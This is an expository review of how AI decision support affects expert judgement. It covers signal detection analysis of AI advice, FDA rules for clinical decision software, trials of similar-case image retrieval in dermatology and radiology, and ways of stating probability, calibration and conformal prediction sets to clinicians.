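People can change how they decide while their overall accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such changes with signal detection theory, which separates two aspects of a yes-or-no judgement. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart. The decision criterion is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.

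Suppose two dermatologists each examine 100 melanomas and 100 harmless lesions.

| | Cautious about saying yes | Quick to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas identified | 60 | 80 |
| Harmless lesions called melanoma | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.29 | −0.29 |

The two measures come from the hit rate H (the share of melanomas identified) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless lesions called melanoma):

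d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. The two dermatologists are equally accurate and equally good at telling the lesions apart. However, the first misses 40 melanomas, while the second misses 20 but raises 20 more false alarms.

Benk and Miller's 290 participants were lay people recruited online in the UK. They looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, in ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without. The AI's help came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions:

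- no AI
- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations
- the exploration of evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the criterion did. People without AI were cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered this by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The AI condition without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could have been due to chance. People in that condition took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

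The explanation therefore seems to have made people more willing to say yes without making them better at the task. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but a lower criterion is not always worse. Participants started out very cautious, so they missed many themes that were present, and even the largest shift left them cautious. A similar shift might save lives in cancer screening but lead to more false accusations in a criminal investigation. The concern is that a choice of display can change the balance of errors without anyone intending it.

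The evidence that evaluative AI avoids the shift is weaker than the headline result suggests. The effects of evaluative AI and a plain recommendation on the criterion differed by only 0.10, and Benk and Miller report no direct test of this difference.

They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were participants who knew more about the task, not professionals. Greater knowledge improved sensitivity and had no overall effect on the criterion. The lack of an overall effect does not establish that a recommendation shifted the criterion equally for people with more and less knowledge.

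### The dispute over explanations in medicine

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods were unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap can mark part of a chest X-ray as important, but it doesn't show what in that area influenced the model's output. Doctors may assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues wanted hospitals to rely instead on thorough testing of a model's performance, and thought explanations were more useful to developers and auditors.

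One reply is the objection made to Krishnan, that evidence about many cases may not reveal an error in a particular case. For example, a model might predict heart failure correctly in 90% of cases but lack information about an operation a patient had last month. The patient's doctor could notice the omission if an explanation listed the model's inputs.

Another reply is that other kinds of explanation may still help even though heatmaps failed. Jabbour, for example, concluded that researchers need to develop better explanation tools. Miller blames recommending first and explaining afterwards, and Rudin would replace the black box with a model that doctors can understand.

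The critics are more convincing about heatmaps and similar explanations of single images. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial were misled even though they saw evidence that the model was relying on the wrong thing. It is less clear whether the critics are right about explanations that a doctor can compare with a patient's record or a clinical guideline, because these give the doctor something definite to check.

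### What the US regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a doctor's ability to check a recommendation as a reason to regulate software less. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals or make recommendations to them. It must also let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any condition can still be legal, but it is subject to FDA oversight as a device.

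FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on these conditions, is final but not legally binding. To meet the condition on independent review, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
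- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data

The third item resembles the evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues wanted, while the fourth concerns the individual case. The FDA describes software that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. The software identifies the clinical guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and points out any missing information. A doctor can check all of this without knowing how the software works internally. Developers should provide enough background however complex or secret their software is, but should put the most important information first to avoid overloading doctors.

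Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because FDA believes a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that predicts the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours therefore remains a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

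The exclusion of images also limits the guidance's reach. Software that diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph is a device no matter what explanation it gives, even if it presents evidence for and against each option instead of making a recommendation.

FDA's recommendations for software that qualifies mostly concern what a doctor can review, not whether doctors who review it catch more errors. FDA says only that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". Jabbour's results suggest this is too little, since a clinician can have the relevant information on the screen and still follow a wrong prediction.

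In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

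## When do similar past cases help an expert decide?

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by calling the case typical of a condition, as the epilepsy physicians in Liedeker and colleagues' study did. Software can support such a reason by searching an archive for similar cases and showing how each turned out. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, describes these cases as precedents that help especially with rare or complex conditions. In trials with doctors and medical students, accuracy gains range from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

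### How retrieval works

To compare two scans, a neural network first turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the network to give similar numbers to images of the same disease. Comparing the scans pixel by pixel is of little use, because a small shift in the patient's position changes almost every pixel.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A new lesion has the vector (0.8, 0.3), and two archived lesions have (0.7, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9). Their straight-line distances from the new lesion are 0.14 and 0.85, so the software would show the lesion with (0.7, 0.4) first. Real vectors are much longer, sometimes with more than a thousand numbers.

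Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, describe how this works in software from Siemens Healthineers for reading chest CT scans:

1. The radiologist outlines a suspicious region on one slice of the scan.
2. A neural network turns the region into a vector.
3. The software measures the distance from this vector to those of 13,658 archived regions, which come from 621 patients with 69 lung diseases.
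4. It lists the eight most similar diseases, with archived images of each and reference text from a medical publisher.

The radiologist then compares the images and makes the diagnosis. The archived diagnoses are useful because they are based on evidence beyond the image, such as a tissue sample or the later course of the illness.

### Evidence about the patient or about the model

A dermatologist who finds that six of 20 similar past lesions were melanomas has evidence about the patient, even if no model has made a diagnosis. This evidence can help justify a biopsy if the archive is reliable and the lesions are alike in medically relevant ways.

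If software diagnoses melanoma and then shows similar lesions to explain why, the explanation is faithful only if the model used those cases to reach its diagnosis. A model that adopts the most common diagnosis among the six nearest cases does use them. Most image classifiers don't consult an archive when they make a diagnosis, so similar images found afterwards show at best which images the network represents as alike. The dermatologist can still treat them as evidence about the lesion, but can't use them to check how the model reached its answer.

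Prototype models avoid this problem by making the comparison part of the decision. In a typical design, the model learns a set of characteristic image parts, called prototypes, for each diagnosis. It scores how closely parts of a new image match each prototype, then calculates the diagnosis from the weighted scores. The prototypes with the highest scores therefore contribute to the output. But the model measures each match by comparing its internal vectors, and a doctor who looks at a prototype and the matching part of the new image may not see what they have in common.

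Prototypes have not yet been shown to improve doctors' decisions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only one study that tested the explanations with clinicians. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the prototypes made them more confident but did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse with them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with prototypes.

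Similar cases have worked better as explanations for lay people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and others in which people classified rows of data or short texts with a model's advice. Seeing nearest-neighbour examples improved their overall performance on both tasks, but highlighting the important features did not improve it on either.

### Skin lesions and eye tumours

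Two trials that used cases as reference material had very different results. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of support. Some saw a neural network's estimated probability for each diagnosis. Others saw similar images with known diagnoses, which the same network had retrieved.

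The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the similar images did not improve it. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds per lesion with the images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on, which suggests they had begun to ignore them.

In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues changed some of the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with unaltered probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3 with altered ones. The altered probabilities misled people at every level of experience, including experts. The researchers did not alter the retrieved images, so the result doesn't show whether misleading cases would do as much harm as misleading probabilities.

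Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, studied a much rarer problem. Thirty-six radiologists in Berlin each read eight MRI scans of diseases in or around the eye, from a set of 48. They could use the retrieval tool for four of the scans, and Google and radiology reference sites for all eight. A specialist who did not know which diagnoses involved the tool counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

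The radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings (63.2%) without the tool and 106 of 144 (73.6%) with it. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the average reading time hardly changed.

Rumberger and colleagues also report larger gains when they group the readings by the tools people actually used:

| Tools used | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 55.9% |
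| Retrieval tool only | 70.6% |
| Both | 83.3% |

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the readers chose which tools to use. People who recognised a disease at once often looked nothing up. Readers looked nothing up in 30% of readings when the retrieval tool was unavailable, but in only 8% when it was available, and the published totals imply that they were right in about 80% of these readings. The "ordinary references only" group is therefore missing many easy cases of the kind included in the "retrieval tool only" group. The 10-point difference between readings with and without the tool available is more reliable, because the researchers decided when each person had it.

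With the tool, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 scans, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. For three of those nine, two of the three radiologists who worked without the tool were right, but none of the three who used it were. Five of the paper's authors may benefit if the software is licensed commercially.

### Chest scans

Interstitial lung diseases, a large group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs, are a natural test for retrieving similar cases because many of them are rare and look alike on a CT scan. *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which eight readers were shown the three most similar cases for each of 80 scans. In an example reproduced by AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, all three retrieved cases had nonspecific interstitial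 pneumonia, the correct diagnosis. The four readers who had first chosen another disease all corrected themselves.

The archive covered only four diseases, though. Some of those readers had first suspected a smoking-related disease that was not among the four, so a list of the diseases covered might have helped them almost as much as the images did.

In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) tested the Siemens software with three medical students and three residents (doctors in specialist training). Haubold and colleagues tested a prototype of it with five residents. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) had two residents read 14 scans without the Siemens software and again with it six weeks later. In *Impact of a content-based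 image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) tested a different product with eight radiologists.

| Study | Readers | Could use reference works without the tool | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | No | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | No | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | No | 18.4% | 33.6% |
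| Choe and colleagues | 8 readers with varying experience | Yes | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | Yes | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | Yes | 44.9% | 46.7% |

The percentages are not fully comparable because Pogarell's and Haubold's readers could name up to three diseases per scan and were scored as right if any of them was correct. Böttcher's result is three more correct readings out of 28, all by the same resident, and could easily be due to chance.

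Röhrich and colleagues give a more favourable comparison in their summary, 34.7% against 42.2%, but it covers only the readings in which radiologists looked something up, so it has the same weakness as Rumberger's figures by actual use. Röhrich's study showed a clearer benefit in speed, with reading time falling by 31% after statistical adjustment. Several of the study's researchers worked for the company that makes the software, and Siemens employees co-wrote both Haubold's and Pogarell's papers.

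### Why the results differ

The gain from retrieval depends partly on what the tool replaced. In the studies where readers otherwise had no reference works, retrieval added between 15 and 55 percentage points. Where they could already consult books or websites, it added between 2 and 15, and Rumberger's result falls in that range. Hospitals normally have reference works, so the smaller gains are a better guide to what retrieval would add in practice. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the software helps more than a well-written book.

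Information about the patient matters too. Haubold's and Pogarell's residents used versions of the same software on 50 scans each, but with it Pogarell's residents were right almost three times as often as Haubold's. Pogarell's readers knew each patient's main symptoms and whether they smoked, and could filter the results by such characteristics, while Haubold's readers knew only the patient's age and sex. Pogarell's team had also chosen the test scans from diseases that the archive contained.

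Rarity is another plausible reason. Most dermatologists have seen thousands of moles and can compare a new lesion with those they remember, but 28 of the 36 radiologists in Rumberger's study had little or no experience with eye-socket scans. An archive gives them cases they have never seen. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because similar images have also helped with common skin lesions.

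Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, gave nine dermatologists and residents images from the same public archive that Tschandl and colleagues had used. Their accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The display may be the main difference between the two studies. Tschandl's participants saw the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses. Every diagnosis therefore had equal support, and participants had to judge all 28 images by eye. Gassner's participants saw the six closest images, whatever their diagnosis, with coloured borders marking the diagnosis, so if five of the six were moles, they could see the answer at a glance.

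This makes the six images close to a recommendation. Someone who always chose the most common diagnosis among them would have been right 89.2% of the time, slightly more often than the participants were. Participants changed 224 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 20 right ones to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new diagnosis was the most common one among the retrieved images.

Tschandl's display was closer to Miller's evaluative AI because it offered material on every option and left the decision to the doctor. The display's failure suggests that people may not make the effort such a design requires, at least when deciding quickly about a single image.

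The comparison between the two skin studies is only suggestive. Gassner and colleagues had participants diagnose the same images again after one day, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Almost 80% of the lesions were harmless moles, so calling every lesion a mole would have been almost 80% accurate. But the retrieved images did more than encourage that answer, because the number of missed melanomas fell from 21 to 14 out of 64, while the number of other lesions mistaken for melanoma fell from 171 to 81.

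The archive's labels may explain why Röhrich's readers gained so little accuracy. The software searched scans that experts had labelled with 19 visual patterns, such as honeycombing, rather than with verified diagnoses. A radiologist could learn that a patient's lungs showed honeycombing like those of other patients, but not which disease those patients had. The software also listed possible diseases, but Röhrich and colleagues recommended adding verified diagnoses to the archive.

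Studies disagree on whether beginners or experts benefit more from seeing similar cases. In Pogarell's study, the students gained more than the residents and almost caught up with them. In Böttcher's study, however, the expert found the software relevant in 27 of 28 cases, while the residents found it relevant in only about half of theirs. Beginners have more to learn from similar cases, but experts may be better at judging which cases are truly similar.

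### Six melanomas among twenty lesions

Suppose a dermatologist is unsure about a lesion, and the software retrieves the 20 most similar ones from its archive. Six of them (30%) were melanomas. With only 20 cases, the true share among lesions like this one could be quite different.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for such a share. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

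[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 20, this gives 0.332 ± 0.187, or about 15% to 52%. Based on these cases, melanoma could be anywhere from fairly unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the dermatologist's threshold for removing a lesion. If the dermatologist would remove any lesion with at least a 10% chance of being a melanoma, they would remove this one at any value in the interval. If the threshold is 25%, these cases are not enough to decide. Even if none of the 20 lesions were melanomas, the interval would run from 0% to 16%, so the dermatologist could not rule out melanoma from these cases alone.

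Retrieving more cases narrows the interval around the estimated melanoma rate. If 60 of 200 retrieved lesions were melanomas, the interval would be about 24% to 37%. But the 200th lesion will be less like the patient's than the 20th, so the estimate becomes more precise while describing a less relevant group of lesions.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Haubold's archive averages 22 regions per patient, so several of the nearest images could come from one person. If the 20 images came from only ten patients, three of whom had melanoma, the interval would widen to about 11% to 60%. A display should therefore count patients rather than images.

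Even a precise share describes the archive first and the clinic second, because it also depends on the base rate of melanoma in each.

### What counts as similar

A network may match two photographs because they have the same lighting, while a dermatologist cares about the lesion's border. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) discusses this "semantic gap" between what software extracts from an image and what the image means to the user. One remedy is to let users mark the relevant results and search again.

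Another remedy is to train the network on diagnoses, as Gassner and colleagues did. Images with the same diagnosis then tend to be close together, but the retrieved cases are no longer independent of the network's own diagnosis. If the network misclassifies an unusual melanoma as a mole, it will place the image near moles and retrieve moles. Those moles may all be correctly diagnosed, and the dermatologist may treat them as separate pieces of evidence, even though the network retrieved them all because of the same error.

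Such errors are more common for some diagnoses than others. When Gassner and colleagues searched with an image of a mole, an average of 95% of the six nearest images were also moles. The average was 69% for melanomas and 56% for actinic keratoses, which made up only a small part of the archive.

The user can also introduce an error. In the lung software, the radiologist outlines the region to search with, so outlining an unimportant region will bring up cases that resemble that region. Böttcher and colleagues found that the top result matched at least one visual pattern in the outlined region in 45 of 61 searches.

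### What the archive leaves out or gets wrong

An archive can only return the kinds of cases it contains. The lung software in Böttcher's study had no healthy scans to retrieve, so a search from a healthy scan would still produce a list of diseases. Tschandl and colleagues left out skin lesions with ambiguous tissue reports. This made it easier to judge which answers were correct, but it also removed the kind of lesion a dermatologist might most want help with.

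The loan example has a similar gap. The bank knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The 50 most similar borrowers may have had the same income and missed payments as the applicant, but been approved partly because of something the bank did not record, such as a loan officer's good impression of them. Their 18% default rate could then understate the applicant's risk.

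Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. In the public skin archive, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed just over half of the diagnoses. The rest relied on follow-up, expert agreement or a specialised microscope. Suppose two of the 14 retrieved lesions recorded as harmless were melanomas that nobody had removed. The true number of melanomas would then be eight of 20, or 40%. The Wilson interval would not account for this error, because it covers only chance variation in which cases the archive contains.

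None of these trials deliberately showed doctors past cases with wrong outcomes, so how often doctors would notice is unknown. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues gave language models borderline refund and warranty requests together with similar past cases. When the researchers reversed the recorded decisions in those cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate moved 24.9 percentage points towards the false records, but they detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. These results don't show how a dermatologist would react.

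Doctors could judge the records better if the software showed how each outcome was verified. A dermatologist could then give more weight to a mole examined in a laboratory than to one that experts judged harmless from a photograph.

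## How should probability and confidence be stated to an expert?

A dermatologist who learns that six of the 20 most similar archived lesions were melanomas might sum this up as "30% melanoma". Diagnostic software often shows a single percentage of this kind beside a diagnosis. But an expert who has to decide whether to operate needs three pieces of information, and displays often merge them:

- the probability of the outcome, such as a 30% chance that this lesion is a melanoma
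- the uncertainty about that probability, which is large here because 20 cases are compatible with anything from about 15% to 52%
- the system's record on cases like this one, such as how many of the lesions it rated near 30% turned out to be melanomas

A probability of 50% can mean that half of several thousand very similar lesions in the training data were melanomas, or that the training data contained almost nothing like this lesion. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and can in principle be reduced with more training data. An ordinary classifier's probabilities reflect only aleatoric uncertainty at best, so developers need another method to detect epistemic uncertainty. One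 such method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times, with different random parts switched off each time, and measures how much the results vary.

Some displays use a number that is easy to mistake for a probability. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high school students looked for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays with a model's help. The screen showed a "confidence" of |2p − 1|, where p was the model's probability that the disease was present. A probability of 75% therefore appeared as 50% confidence, which a student could easily have read as even odds.

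### How developers check calibration

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call a model calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. To check this, a developer groups past predictions by their probability and counts the outcomes. Suppose a model has rated 1,000 lesions:

| Predicted probability of melanoma | Lesions | Melanomas | Observed share |
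|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 30% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The model estimates low risks accurately but overestimates high ones. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (700 × 0 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 4 percentage points. This low average can falsely reassure a dermatologist looking at a lesion rated 80%, where the gap is 20 points.

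Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every one of these lesions a probability of 13.5% would be perfectly calibrated, because 135 of the 1,000 were melanomas, but it couldn't distinguish between any two lesions.

Neural networks usually produce scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues point out that nothing in the calculation makes these scores match real frequencies, even though they look like probabilities. Developers can correct the scores using cases they held back from training. In the example, they would lower the 80% score to 60%.

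The check is only as reliable as the recorded diagnoses. Baltay and colleagues had one radiologist and two radiology residents regrade the 50 X-rays in their experiment. Of the 25 that the public archive recorded as healthy, the panel confirmed only six, and it placed 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased. The three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images, so their final grades aren't necessarily correct either. But a model could match the archive's labels very well and still look badly calibrated against the panel's grades.

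### Moving a probability from one hospital to another

A model calibrated in one hospital can be miscalibrated in another because the second hospital has different scanners, patients or standards for recording a diagnosis. The simplest reason is a difference in how common the disease is.

Suppose 10% of the lesions in the archive are melanomas, but only 2% of those in the dermatologist's clinic are. Suppose also that 27% of melanomas and 7% of harmless lesions look like the one on the screen.

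| | Archive | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas that look like this one | 270 of 1,000 | 54 of 200 |
| Harmless lesions that look like this one | 630 of 9,000 | 686 of 9,800 |
| Melanomas among the lookalikes | 270 of 900 (30%) | 54 of 740 (7.3%) |

The dermatologist doesn't need to know the 27% and the 7% to make this correction. It is enough to know the two base rates and the 30%, if the calculation uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

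1. In the archive, the odds of melanoma before anyone looks at the lesion are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111.
2. Among similar lesions in the archive, the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429.
3. The lesion's appearance has multiplied the odds by 0.429 ÷ 0.111, or about 3.9. This is the likelihood ratio.
4. In the clinic, the odds start at 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by the unrounded likelihood ratio gives 0.0787.
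5. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.0787 ÷ 1.0787, or about 7%.

A dermatologist who removes any lesion with at least a 10% chance of being a melanoma would operate at 30% but not at 7%. Applying the same correction to the range of 15% to 52% gives about 3% to 17%. That range includes the 10% threshold, so the 20 cases don't settle the question in the clinic either.

The correction assumes that melanomas look the same in the archive and the clinic, and that harmless lesions do too. The second assumption is doubtful if the archive consists of lesions that doctors found suspicious enough to remove, since a clinic also sees many ordinary moles. If only 3.5% of the clinic's harmless lesions looked like this one, the probability of melanoma would be about 14%, and the dermatologist would operate after all. The clinic also has to know its own base rate, which it can learn only by following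 up its patients.

An expert often has information about the patient that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues show that a probability can be perfectly calibrated given the model's information and still lead to a worse decision if the expert trusts it over better private information. Likelihood ratios offer a way to combine the model's information with the expert's, because the expert can supply the starting odds.

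The University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial of this idea, but the trial has no results yet. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, about 100 clinicians will each read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses. They will then see either the AI's probabilities or their own estimates updated by the AI's likelihood ratios, with or without a 95% interval. Half the AI's predictions will be deliberately misleading.

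Updating a clinician's first estimate with the AI's output can count the same evidence twice, for example when both already reflect the same blood test.

### Weight of evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is awkward to do in one's head, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. Suppose a lesion in the clinic has three relevant features, with invented likelihood ratios:

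| | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 49 | | −5.6 |
| Recent change of colour | 4 | +2 |
| Asymmetry | 2 | +1 |
| Regular border | ½ | −1 |
| Total | | −3.6 |

A total of −3.6 means odds of about 1 to 12, or a probability of 7.5%.

Unlike the percentage alone, the table shows that the lesion's appearance favours melanoma, with a combined weight of +2, and that the probability is low only because melanoma is rare in this clinic. If the patient's history puts the starting probability at 10% instead of 2%, the dermatologist can change the first row and keep the others, which gives a final probability of about 31%. The table also lists evidence for and against a diagnosis, as evaluative AI requires.

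Weights measured separately for each feature can be added only if the features are independent both among melanomas and among harmless lesions. Asymmetric lesions probably tend to have irregular borders, so adding the full weight of both features would exaggerate the evidence. A developer can instead measure the weight of the border among asymmetric lesions only. The total is then correct, but each feature's weight depends on the order in which the developer adds the features. SHAP handles the same problem by averaging over every order.

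As with similar past cases, the table is a faithful explanation only if the software calculates its probability this way. If someone used patient records to work out the weights separately, the table is evidence about the lesion but not about the software.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to give the expert a list of diagnoses that is long when the model is unsure and short when it is not. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

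1. The developer takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. For each case, the developer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis got 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. The position is the number of cases plus one, multiplied by the target and rounded up if necessary: (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.82.
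4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.82 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 18%.

Suppose the model assigns a new lesion a 55% probability of being basal cell carcinoma, 25% actinic keratosis, 12% melanoma and 8% a harmless mole. The list contains the first two diagnoses.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the correct diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

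However, the 90% is an average over cases. Among 1,000 lesions, the lists might include the correct diagnosis for 855 of 900 moles (95%) and only 45 of 100 melanomas (45%), or 900 of the 1,000 overall (90%). Hullman and colleagues found published papers that wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized" or "individualized". Developers can set a separate target for each group of patients, but this takes more data.

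The guarantee also fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones, say because the hospital buys a new camera or the software moves to a clinic where melanoma is rarer. Even without such a change, the true rate for a threshold based on any one set of 99 cases typically differs from the 90% target by about three percentage points.

A more serious problem for doctors is that the list does not reflect how harmful a mistake would be. In the example, it omits melanoma, at 12%, although the dermatologist would remove any lesion with a 10% chance of melanoma. Lists can also include too many classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that lists for images of cervical cells reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts had not considered.

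Showing the probabilities beside the list would let the dermatologist notice the melanoma. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype for lung cancer that does this. If the prototype's list contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the doctor should conclude that the measurements do not show whether the patient will respond, and consider closer monitoring or further tests.

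### Do confidence figures improve decisions?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) asked 72 lay people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals. These participants adopted the model's answer more often than the others did when the model's confidence was above 80%, but the two groups differed little when it was lower.

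People should use confidence this way, but doing so did not make their final answers more accurate. They mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and their own judgement was no better than the model's when its confidence was low. People can use a confidence figure to decide when to rely on their own judgement, but this helps only if they have knowledge the model lacks.

Experts are more likely to have such knowledge, but the cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the oesophagus, found that when wrong AI guidance led them to change a correct decision, they had tended to be less confident and the AI's assessment had often been unstable.

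Studies with professionals are few and mostly small. The results so far are mixed:

- *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself was misleading in those cases.
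- *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* had nine physicians assess a model's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. Showing uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut the review time from 45 to 39 seconds. This is good news only if the physicians still noticed the bad outlines.
- *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people who plan nurses' shifts felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relationship with how well they performed.
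- *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that radiologists supported by a model were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The model on its own had given its maximum confidence, 10 out of 10, to every one of its wrong predictions.

A good display also doesn't help if experts disregard the system. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong and received correct AI advice adopted it only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 decisions). When they were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.

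Stating the system's overall record doesn't solve this. In another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, and explanations did not improve their accuracy. A record for similar cases might be more useful than an overall figure, because people could use it to judge which answers to doubt.

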